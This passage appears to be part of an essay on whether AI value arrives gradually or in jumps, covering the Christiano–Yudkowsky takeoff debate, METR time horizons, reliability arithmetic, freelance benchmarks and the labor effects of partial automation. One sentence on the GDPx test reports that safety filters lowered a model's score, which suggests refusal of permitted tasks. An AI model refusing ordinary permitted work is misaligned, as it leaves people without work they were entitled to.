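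AI Impacts answers with an economic argument. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would know this and would build the faster gun as soon as they could make it for slightly less than a hundred times the price of an ordinary one. If an ordinary gun is worth $100, the faster one is worth $10,000 but might at first cost $9,900 to make. Speed and usefulness would jump, but the gain after costs would start at only $100 and grow as manufacturing got cheaper.

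The gun makers, however, know where the threshold is and can reach it by spending more. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. If the fast gun were impossible at any price until a discovery made it cheap, the gain would jump too. *If Anyone Builds It* says that nobody knows where AI's thresholds are or how close current systems have come to them. Without knowing that, a developer can't calculate the value of crossing one.

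A threshold for a single use of AI is weak evidence of a threshold for AI as a whole, because total value may rise smoothly even if every use is all or nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 uses, each of which has no value until AI reaches a certain level of ability on a scale from 0 to 100. If the required levels are spread evenly along the scale, each extra point of ability makes ten more uses possible. But if 900 of the uses require 95 points or more, a system with 94 points can serve at most 100 of them, and most of the value comes near the top of the scale.

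The two sides disagree about how much the requirements cluster. AI Impacts doubts that matching humans is a single threshold, because people differ in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. It also notes that a machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. It admits that people can't use all of a machine's strengths this way, since a human driver can't gain a computer's speed.

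Yudkowsky expects much more clustering. He thinks many of the largest gains require either broad general intelligence or enough power to get around human institutions, and an AI with either of these could probably do nearly everything else. He argued that a vaccine designed in an hour instead of a day is worth little more if approval still takes years. Uses in lightly regulated fields don't face that delay, so his case for clustering is weaker there.

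### What weaker systems could still earn

Yudkowsky accepts that some partial systems are worth buying, so he doesn't hold that value appears only at full generality in the literal sense. Besides his example of profitable translation software, he told Christiano that ten more years without AGI might bring self-driving cars, a far better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a pretty big deal by 2031 without any AGI. His view didn't rule out even 10 percent annual growth from many shallow systems, though he agreed that this would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

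He denied that the decisive system was guaranteed to have a close predecessor with huge earnings. In his view, a prototype could end the world even if no earlier system with 90 percent of its technology had earned a trillion dollars. The earlier earnings could come from different technology, or from a minor use of the same technology. *If Anyone Builds It* commits to even less. It calls thresholds probable but not very important to its main argument, which requires only that AI keeps improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people.

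The work that weaker systems can do depends on the kind of threshold. A feedback threshold concerns only how AI research speeds up, so weaker AI could still be very profitable in every ordinary industry. An outside requirement prevents only particular uses. A threshold in general intelligence would reduce early sales the most, since so many jobs involve something unfamiliar, but weaker systems could still do any task for which shallow skill is enough.

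These concessions make the disagreement hard to settle by watching sales. Christiano argued that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year sometimes should too. Yudkowsky didn't expect many, because he thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold them back. Christiano concluded that they disagreed deeply about how AI would end up but made few different predictions about the years before. Steady income from weak AI would refute the literal claim but not Yudkowsky's own position. It would count more against his position if the technology behind that income became the main route to AGI and was transforming the economy years before AGI arrived.

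## How reliable a system must be before work is handed to it

For most work, the external requirement for an AI system is that it makes few enough mistakes, and how few depends on the job. "Valuable" here means worth using for a buyer who could otherwise pay a person to do the work. A system that is right 60 percent of the time may be very valuable if its failures are obvious, but it may be a liability if they are not.

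### Errors over many steps

Per-step reliability is the chance that a system completes one step of a longer task without an error that ruins the result. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is p to the power n. A system with 99 percent per-step reliability would then complete about 37 percent of 100-step tasks, while one with 99.9 percent would complete about 90 percent.

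A system that does almost every step correctly can still be useless for a long job. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a 100-step task only about once in 170 attempts. But it completes a ten-step task about 60 percent of the time, so a developer could sell it for short tasks well before it can do long ones. Success on long tasks may also come gradually. Raising per-step accuracy from 95 to 99.9 percent means cutting the error rate fiftyfold, which takes more than five years if the error rate halves every year.

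The formula assumes that one error ruins the whole task, but people on long projects make many mistakes and fix most of them. If a system makes errors in 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its rate of harmful errors falls to 0.1 percent per step, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Such repair seems to matter in practice. METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that AI was managing longer tasks mainly because it had become more reliable and better at adapting to its mistakes.

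Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a system works on 100-step tasks and errs on 1 percent of steps on average, but half the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9 percent. It completes about 90 percent of the easy tasks and 15 percent of the hard ones, or 53 percent overall. If every step had a 1 percent error rate, it would complete about 37 percent.

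Real systems tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar finding from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). When a system tried the same METR task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. A buyer who learns which tasks a system always completes can hand over just those, but running the system again after a failure helps less than it would if failures were independent.

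### Time horizons at 50, 80 and 99 percent

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times software engineers and other professionals on a set of tasks, runs each AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's success to human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the system takes, and an AI system usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person.

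In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In his model, a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it. The system therefore has a half-life, which equals its 50 percent horizon. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through two days' work.

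If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 to the power t/T, and the horizon for a success rate q is T × ln q / ln 0.5. The 80 percent horizon should therefore be 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth of it. A system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of under nine minutes.

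Ord also converted these ratios into delays. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon, and each further nine of reliability (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) takes about two more years. METR (2026) later estimated that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which would shorten the four-year delay to a little over two years.

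The table compares Ord's prediction with measurements from METR's original set of 170 tasks. The pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Ord, the pairs for o3 and GPT-5 come from the forum user tdko, and the last pair comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon as measured | Measured 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
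|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

From the first system to the last, the 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon less than doubled. A buyer who needs 80 percent reliability would have seen much less progress than the headline 50 percent figure shows.

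Some of that gap comes from the way METR fits its curves. METR (2026) explained in March that AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. On a larger set of 228 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to over 2 hours. METR had also just corrected a statistical mistake that had lowered the 80 percent horizons of all systems. Ord's ratio still looks too optimistic, but probably by less than the bottom row of the table suggests.

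Ord himself abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 of the 50 percent horizon, which is closer to the measurements. But the 99 percent horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50 percent horizon, so the system with the ten-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long. He calls the 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain, though much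 useful work depends on them.

Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. If tasks differ in difficulty, most of the successes at long lengths come from the easier ones, so the average curve can suggest a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant or rising within every task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. In METR's older data, these attempts are evidence against a falling rate for five leading models, under assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

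The cause of the failures matters to buyers because even short tasks are risky if the system is prone to fail early in any task. If some tasks are harder for it than others, it may already be nearly perfect at some of them. The clustering in repeated attempts suggests that differences between tasks explain at least part of the pattern.

### METR's warnings

METR (2026) warns that a 50 percent horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand all shorter tasks to the system. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to detect. Nobody can yet measure a 99 percent horizon, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1 percent of them.

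Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain even at a 50 percent success rate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

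The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and visual computer use. Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's figures for how long tasks take humans also come from people new to the project, who are slower than the employees an AI system would replace.

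METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems kept improving where a computer can check the answer, but were weaker where the work took judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, and finds that the 80 percent horizon for that work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

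### When handing over work pays

A buyer needs to know what an AI system's failures will cost as well as how often it fails. Suppose a person would do a job for h. The AI system costs a to run and succeeds with probability q, and checking its work costs v. The checker catches a share d of the failures, and a person then redoes the job for h. Each failure that the checker misses causes a loss of L. Handing over the job pays if

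a + v + (1 − q)(d × h + (1 − d) × L) < h.

Whether a system is reliable enough to be given a job depends partly on how much a missed failure costs. Suppose a job costs $100 to do by hand, and an AI system that costs $2 to run succeeds at it 60 percent of the time. A $15 check catches 90 percent of the failures, and a person redoes those jobs by hand. If a missed failure costs $1,000, the expected cost of using the system is 17 + 0.4 × (90 + 100), or $93, slightly less than the $100 cost of doing the job by hand. If a missed failure costs $2,000, the expected cost rises to $133, and the system is no longer worth using.

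Solving the rule for q gives the success rate the buyer needs. The last column assumes that nobody checks, so v and d are both zero.

| Loss from a missed failure | Success rate needed with the $15 check | Success rate needed without checking |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 56% | 90.2% |
| $2,000 | 71% | 95.1% |
| $10,000 | 92% | 99.0% |
| $100,000 | 99.2% | 99.90% |
| $1 million | 99.92% | 99.990% |

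If the checker catches every failure, L no longer matters and the rule reduces to a + v < q × h. In the example, a success rate of just over 17 percent would be enough. A very unreliable system can therefore be worth using when its failures are obvious, such as a program that won't run or a picture the client dislikes. This favors Christiano's view that mediocre systems can find buyers. But checking has to be much cheaper than doing the job. If it takes $60 of a person's time to check $100 worth of work, the first office's cost rises from $93 to $138.

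More reliable systems may be harder to check. METR expects that an AI system needing half as many human interventions would fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take more work. Suppose the success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, but the remaining failures are subtler and the checker catches only 70 percent of them. In the $1,000 case, the expected cost falls only from $93 to $91.

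Sorting jobs can help more than improving the system. In the $2,000 case, suppose the jobs are split evenly between a kind the system gets right 95 percent of the time and a kind it gets right only 25 percent of the time, so the average is still 60 percent. A buyer who can tell the two kinds apart in advance hands over only the first, at $31.50 each, and pays a person $100 for each of the others. The average cost is about $66 a job, compared with $133 for handing over everything.

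The rule so far leaves out human mistakes. If a person makes an undetected mistake on a share e of jobs, the true cost of using a person is h + eL, which replaces h throughout the rule. With a loss of $100,000 and a human failure rate of 0.5 percent, the success rate a system needs when its work is checked falls from 99.2 to about 94.5 percent. Buyers who demand perfection from software, but not from their staff, will adopt the software later than the costs justify.

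### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

Programmers are well placed to check an AI system's work, since they can read the code and run it. But AI slowed some of them down in a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

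Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. In terms of the hand-over rule, prompting, waiting, checking and correcting together took longer than h. The setting was hard for AI because developers who know a project well can do the work quickly themselves, and strict quality standards leave more to check and fix.

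METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers and from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the new ones.

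METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls these data an unreliable signal. Many developers would no longer take part if they might have to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers may also have held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial admits leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR, which thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

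The refusals show that developers considered the tools worth using. But in the first trial, the developers' own estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points. People may buy a weak system because they overestimate it, so early sales are imperfect evidence of its value to the buyer.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. METR nevertheless estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for most of the speedup.

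### Freelance projects handed over whole

Other tests measure how often an AI system can do a whole job without help. The best known is the Remote Labor Index, built at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

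The best system scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 4.17 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, the highest score as of July 2026. The Decoder puts Fable 5 at 16.1 percent and the combined value of the projects at $144,000.

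An average project is therefore worth $600 and takes a professional about 25 hours. Under the rule a + v < q × h, clients who caught every failure could spend up to $95 per project on running Fable 5 and checking its work. At the original 2.5 percent success rate, they could have spent only $15. A client can check a short animation for much less than $95, but probably not a set of building plans. The calculation is rough because the projects that AI completes may be cheaper than average.

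The automation rate counts work that is almost good enough as a failure, even if a freelancer might finish it in a few hours, so it understates AI's value to someone who keeps a professional involved. But it may also make AI look closer to replacing freelancers than it is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could automate whole professions.

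In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a newer test that also reports what the AI costs to run. It uses long tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12 percent of tasks at an average of $51.41 per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9 percent at $16.29. No system completed any of the law tasks. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered Opus's score. Before the cost of checking, these results work out to about $428 per completed task for Opus and $149 for Carbon. If each check costs $20 and catches every failure, handing over a task saves money when a person would charge more than about $595 for Opus, or $333 for Carbon. For these buyers, the cheaper system is the better choice, although it fails slightly more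 often.

### Why the last errors cost most to remove

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Fleming et al., 2026) explains why making AI so reliable that nobody has to check it is often a poor investment. Accuracy improves with more data, more computing power and larger models, but with diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost vastly more than getting to good. Each further improvement also prevents fewer errors than the last. Once the next improvement would cost more than it saves, the cheapest choice is to stop and have people deal with the remaining errors.

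Suppose a company processes a million documents a year and each error costs $100 to fix. Halving the error rate from 10 to 5 percent saves $5 million a year. If that costs $200,000 a year and each later halving costs ten times as much as the one before, the second costs $2 million and saves $2.5 million, so it is still worth buying. The third would cost $20 million and save $1.25 million, so the company stops at an error rate of 2.5 percent and keeps staff to fix 25,000 documents a year.

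On this account, partial automation can remain the cheapest arrangement for as long as costs stay the same, which supports the idea that weaker systems have a market. But the best stopping point changes as AI improves. A developer that sells to thousands of companies can also spread the cost of a third halving of the error rate among them, which no single customer could do. And when each error costs far more than $100, stopping at 2.5 percent may leave the system too dangerous to use.

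### Driverless taxis

A buyer can prevent harm by checking a translation or a computer program before using it. But a taxi company can examine the result of a journey only after the car has arrived or crashed, so d is zero unless someone watches during the trip.

Suppose a driver costs $15 for a five-mile trip, automated driving costs $5, and a serious crash costs $1 million. A safety driver who watches the road could prevent most crashes but would also cost $15, so the automated trip would cost $20, more than an ordinary taxi. Without a safety driver, the company saves $10 a trip, which covers at most one more crash than human drivers would have per 100,000 trips, or 500,000 miles. If human drivers also crash once in 500,000 miles, the system can crash at most twice as often as they do.

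Yudkowsky's imaginary primate, with ten times the human accident rate, would cause nine extra crashes per 100,000 taxi trips. Those crashes would cost an average of $90 per trip, while using the primate would save only $10. A weaker driving system could therefore be impressive and still have no value as a replacement for a taxi driver. The reliability threshold for this use of AI may be stricter in practice than these costs imply, since regulators and passengers may not accept a system that is merely as safe as a person.

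A company can lower the threshold by choosing which jobs its cars do. It can run them only on streets and in weather where they have proved reliable, much as the buyer in the sorting example hands over only the easier jobs. It can also design a car to stop safely and call a remote operator when it encounters something unfamiliar, so that some failures that would have caused crashes cause delays instead.

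Weaker driving systems also have a market in private cars. The owner is already behind the wheel and can take over when the system fails, so there is no need to pay someone else to supervise it. Carmakers could therefore sell lane-keeping and automatic braking long before any company could run a driverless taxi.

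## What it is worth to automate 90 percent of a job

A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, no matter how much of the driving the software does. Many office workers can do something else while software handles its part of their job, so the software's value depends on how large that part is. To isolate this effect, suppose that AI does its tasks as well as a person would and that a worker can do the remaining tasks exactly as before. "Valuable" here means that an hour of human work produces more, or that a buyer pays less for the same work.

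### The arithmetic of the remaining share

Suppose a surveyor spends ten hours writing a report, and AI takes over nine hours of that work at no cost. The surveyor can now write ten reports in the time one used to take. In general, if AI takes over a share f of working time, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

Having to check the AI's work reduces the gain a good deal. If checking takes the surveyor 20 percent of the time the work used to take, nine hours of work become 1.8 hours of checking. Each report then takes 2.8 hours, and output per worker rises only 3.6-fold. Computer scientists use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

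| Share of working time AI takes over | Output per worker without checking | Output per worker if checking takes 20% of the former time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | No limit from labor | 5 times |

Raising automation from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten if nobody has to check the AI's work, but increases it by only about a third if somebody does. At 90 percent, halving the checking time would raise output to 5.3 times its level before automation, slightly more than if AI also took over the surveyor's last hour of work. A developer may therefore gain more by making its system's work easier to check than by automating more tasks.

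### Ninety percent of tasks, hours or value

The formula uses hours, but people who say that AI can do 90 percent of a job often mean 90 percent of its tasks. Suppose a lawyer has ten tasks. Nine of them take 16 hours a week in total, and the tenth, negotiating, takes 24. AI that does the first nine has automated 90 percent of the tasks but only 40 percent of the hours. The lawyer's output therefore rises by two-thirds, whereas automating 90 percent of the hours would have raised it tenfold.

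The share of hours automated can be misleading too, because some hours are worth more than others. Suppose another lawyer spends 36 hours a week reviewing documents, which a firm could hire someone to do for $40 an hour, and four hours giving advice worth $400 an hour. The review is worth $1,440 and the advice $1,600. AI that does all the reviewing replaces 90 percent of the lawyer's hours but only 47 percent of the value of the work.

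The value of a task also changes once AI can do it. If document review becomes almost free, it will make up almost none of the job's value at the new prices, and AI will seem to have automated very little. Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by weighting tasks by their value in 2020.

Economists often start from exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans calls these scores a useful map of where the technology might apply, but warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed tasks. He points out that two occupations with the same average score can be different. In one, AI might do half the tasks completely and free half the worker's week. In the other, it might do half of every task, so the worker still has to attend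 to all of them.

Gans also expects firms to adopt AI for several tasks at once, because automating one task changes the return to automating another. For example, software that writes invoices saves little if a clerk still has to type in every order, but much more once other software can read the orders. A partial system could therefore sell poorly on its own but well as part of a package, which would delay early sales even if each tool did its task perfectly.

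### Amodei's remark

At an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York in May 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He credited recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok.

The remark drew attention because Amodei had repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind, or that optimism had become more useful to his company given its political and legal troubles.

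When AI does 90 percent of a job, workers can use the time saved to take on more work or to do the remaining 10 percent more thoroughly. Suppose a lawyer used to spend 100 hours on a case, 90 of them on document review. With AI doing the review, the lawyer could take ten cases and spend ten hours on each, which would be the tenfold gain that Amodei described. Or the lawyer could take two cases and spend 50 hours on each, talking to the client and testing the strategy. The number of cases would then only double, and the rest of the gain would depend on whether clients value the extra attention.

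Every case still needs a worker for the part that AI can't do, but firms may need fewer workers overall. Gans notes that lawyers might simply end up with less legal work to do.

### Demand and the number of workers

Amodei's argument relies on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in total. By the same logic, cheaper legal services would bring in more clients. But if each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, the number of cases has to rise more than tenfold before firms need extra lawyers.

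The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is constant, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies sales by 10 to the power e. Suppose AI makes each worker ten times as productive, wages stay the same, and the price falls in proportion to labor cost per unit. Sales then change by a factor of 10 to the power e, but each worker produces ten times as much, so employment changes by a factor of 10 to the power (e − 1).

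| Elasticity of demand (e) | Sales | Employment | Employment if checking holds the productivity gain to 3.6 times | Employment if wages were only half the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.53 times | 0.13 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No change | No change | 0.18 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 0.25 times |

The first three columns assume the simple tenfold case. When wages make up the whole price, employment rises only if customers spend more in total on the service after it becomes cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about three times as much at a tenth of the price, so total spending and employment both fall by about two-thirds.

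Workers fare much worse in the last column. If half of the original price covers rent, equipment and materials, and those costs don't change, a tenfold gain in labor productivity cuts the price by only 45 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, only a quarter of the jobs then remain. The elasticity would have to be nearly 4 to keep employment unchanged. If sellers don't lower the price at all, customers have no reason to buy more, so only a tenth of the workers remain.

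These elasticities are only illustrative. Gans treats demand as one of the main things a forecaster has to find out about each occupation, but he gives no figures. A single elasticity is also unlikely to hold while a price falls by 90 percent. A family that has put off making a will may pay for one when the price halves, but it won't buy ten when the price has fallen by 90 percent.

Amodei said companies could do the same work with fewer resources or do more with the same resources, and that the second option takes creativity. An industry as a whole can grow only if customers buy more, although a single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause serious disruption. Lichtenberg thinks this warning weakens the optimistic case, because it takes time for new demand to develop and for workers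 to retrain.

The AI can be valuable even if employment falls. In the simple case, a customer who used to pay $1,000 pays $100, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity determines how many more people buy at the new price and how many workers serve them. It also affects the developer, which can charge for 32 times as many uses if e is 1.5 but only about three times as many if e is 0.5.

### What happens to the work that remains

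The remaining 10 percent may need different workers. Gans draws on research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert tasks in an occupation. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and deals with clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall.

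So even an industry that hires more people may no longer need some of its current workers. Lichtenberg observes that greater demand for legal services could help partners in large firms but hurt first-year associates, who would lose the document review they do now.

Employers can also redesign jobs around the work that is left. In an example from Gans, a hospital whose AI reads scans could have its radiologists both consult with physicians and oversee the AI, or it could hire a specialist for the oversight. A study that assumes the old job descriptions would miss much of the effect on workers. Payroll records may not show it either. Gans describes a software engineer who uses the time saved on documentation and routine debugging to improve a tool they enjoy working on. The engineer's job has changed substantially, but their hours and pay have barely changed.

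As the share of a job left to people shrinks, each hour of it can become more valuable. Suppose a firm needs one more hour of a surveyor's work to finish a report worth $2,000. If surveyors are scarce, firms will bid up the price of that hour, at the extreme to almost $2,000. Once a machine can do the work equally well for $300, no firm has reason to pay more than that. Gans argues more generally that better automation can raise the value of the remaining workers, but that its effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

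### Is there a jump at 100 percent?

In the first table, if nobody has to check the work, automating 99 percent of a job raises output per worker a hundredfold, and automating 100 percent removes labor as a limit on output. This suggests that most of AI's value might arrive when it takes over the last human task.

Christiano rejected this idea in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so removing them won't suddenly release a bottleneck. In his live exchange with Yudkowsky, he treated a field's total output as human output plus AI output, with AI overtaking people because its output grows faster. Suppose the two start out equal, human output stays constant and AI output doubles every year. After three years, people produce a ninth of the total. If they all stopped working then, output would fall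 by 11 percent, and AI would make up the loss in about two months.

That sum assumes that people and AI are substitutes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends Christiano's point to tasks that are complements. It shows that, if automation proceeds continuously, firms hand a task to machines exactly when the machine's cost has fallen to the worker's. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes afterward, as the machine's cost falls or its performance improves faster than the worker's.

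For example, suppose a person does the last task in a process for $10, and a machine could do it for $40. If the machine's cost halves every year, the firm switches after two years, when the machine also costs $10 and saves nothing. A year later the machine saves $5. If the worker is a bottleneck and the wage rises to $20, the firm switches a year sooner. A severe bottleneck therefore gives firms a reason to buy an expensive, mediocre machine early, as Christiano would expect. The paper is a preliminary draft with a warning that its numbers will change, but this result doesn't depend on those numbers because it follows from the model's assumptions.

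Yudkowsky replied that the issue had little to do with his own view of how AI would take over, and that Christiano's account poorly described how horses disappeared from vehicles or people from Go. He was right on the second point. In both cases, the machine replaced the whole process at once. Carmakers did not sell cars that needed a horse for the last tenth of the journey, and the best Go programs did not rely on people to choose a shrinking share of their moves.

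The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a similar example. Robots couldn't take crumpled bills from a driver's hand and return change, perhaps in a high wind, as quickly as a human toll taker could. Digital technology eliminated the job anyway, without copying the toll taker's tasks. Forecasts based on the tasks AI still can't do may therefore overestimate how long an occupation will last.

A sudden replacement can happen even when value increases smoothly. A family that switches from a carriage to a car when the two cost about the same gains little on the first day, even though the horse's share of the work drops from 100 percent to zero. Go is a better counterexample because the playing strength of the best program did jump. But that jump came from a better program and would have happened whether or not people had been helping the earlier ones.

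People can also stay in a process after they have stopped improving it. Fuqua summarizes a study by Merali in which people working alone scored about 3.5 out of 7 and the strongest models working alone scored above 6. People who used a model scored about 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong. On Christiano's account, an employer should remove the person as soon as a model alone can score more than 4.35. If the employer waits until models score 6, quality jumps by about 1.65 points when the person is removed. This single study covered tasks that a model could complete without taking actions on its own, so it doesn't show that people are generally a hindrance.

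Employers may delay adopting AI for ordinary reasons. The *'tech economics' directory*, an online collection on technology and growth, argues that existing companies have built their processes around people and must rethink those processes before they can use new technology well. This inertia can hold back a technology for years until a crisis forces an abrupt change. Christiano's exception, in which people refuse to use capable AI and later relent, is an example of such a change.

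Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger when the last human task sets a hard limit on output. Suppose the law requires the surveyor to spend an hour reading and signing each report. With AI doing everything else, the surveyor can finish 40 reports in a 40-hour week, up from four. If the AI can draft 1,000, the other 960 are worthless until the law changes, when output could immediately rise 25-fold. The law prevents the gradual switch in Jones and Tonetti's model because firms can't use a mediocre machine for the signature at any price.

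Yudkowsky raised a case like this in the live exchange, asking what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the work of journal editors. Christiano answered that he was predicting a doubling of overall output with all the real bottlenecks included. He said his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper prevented that doubling forever.

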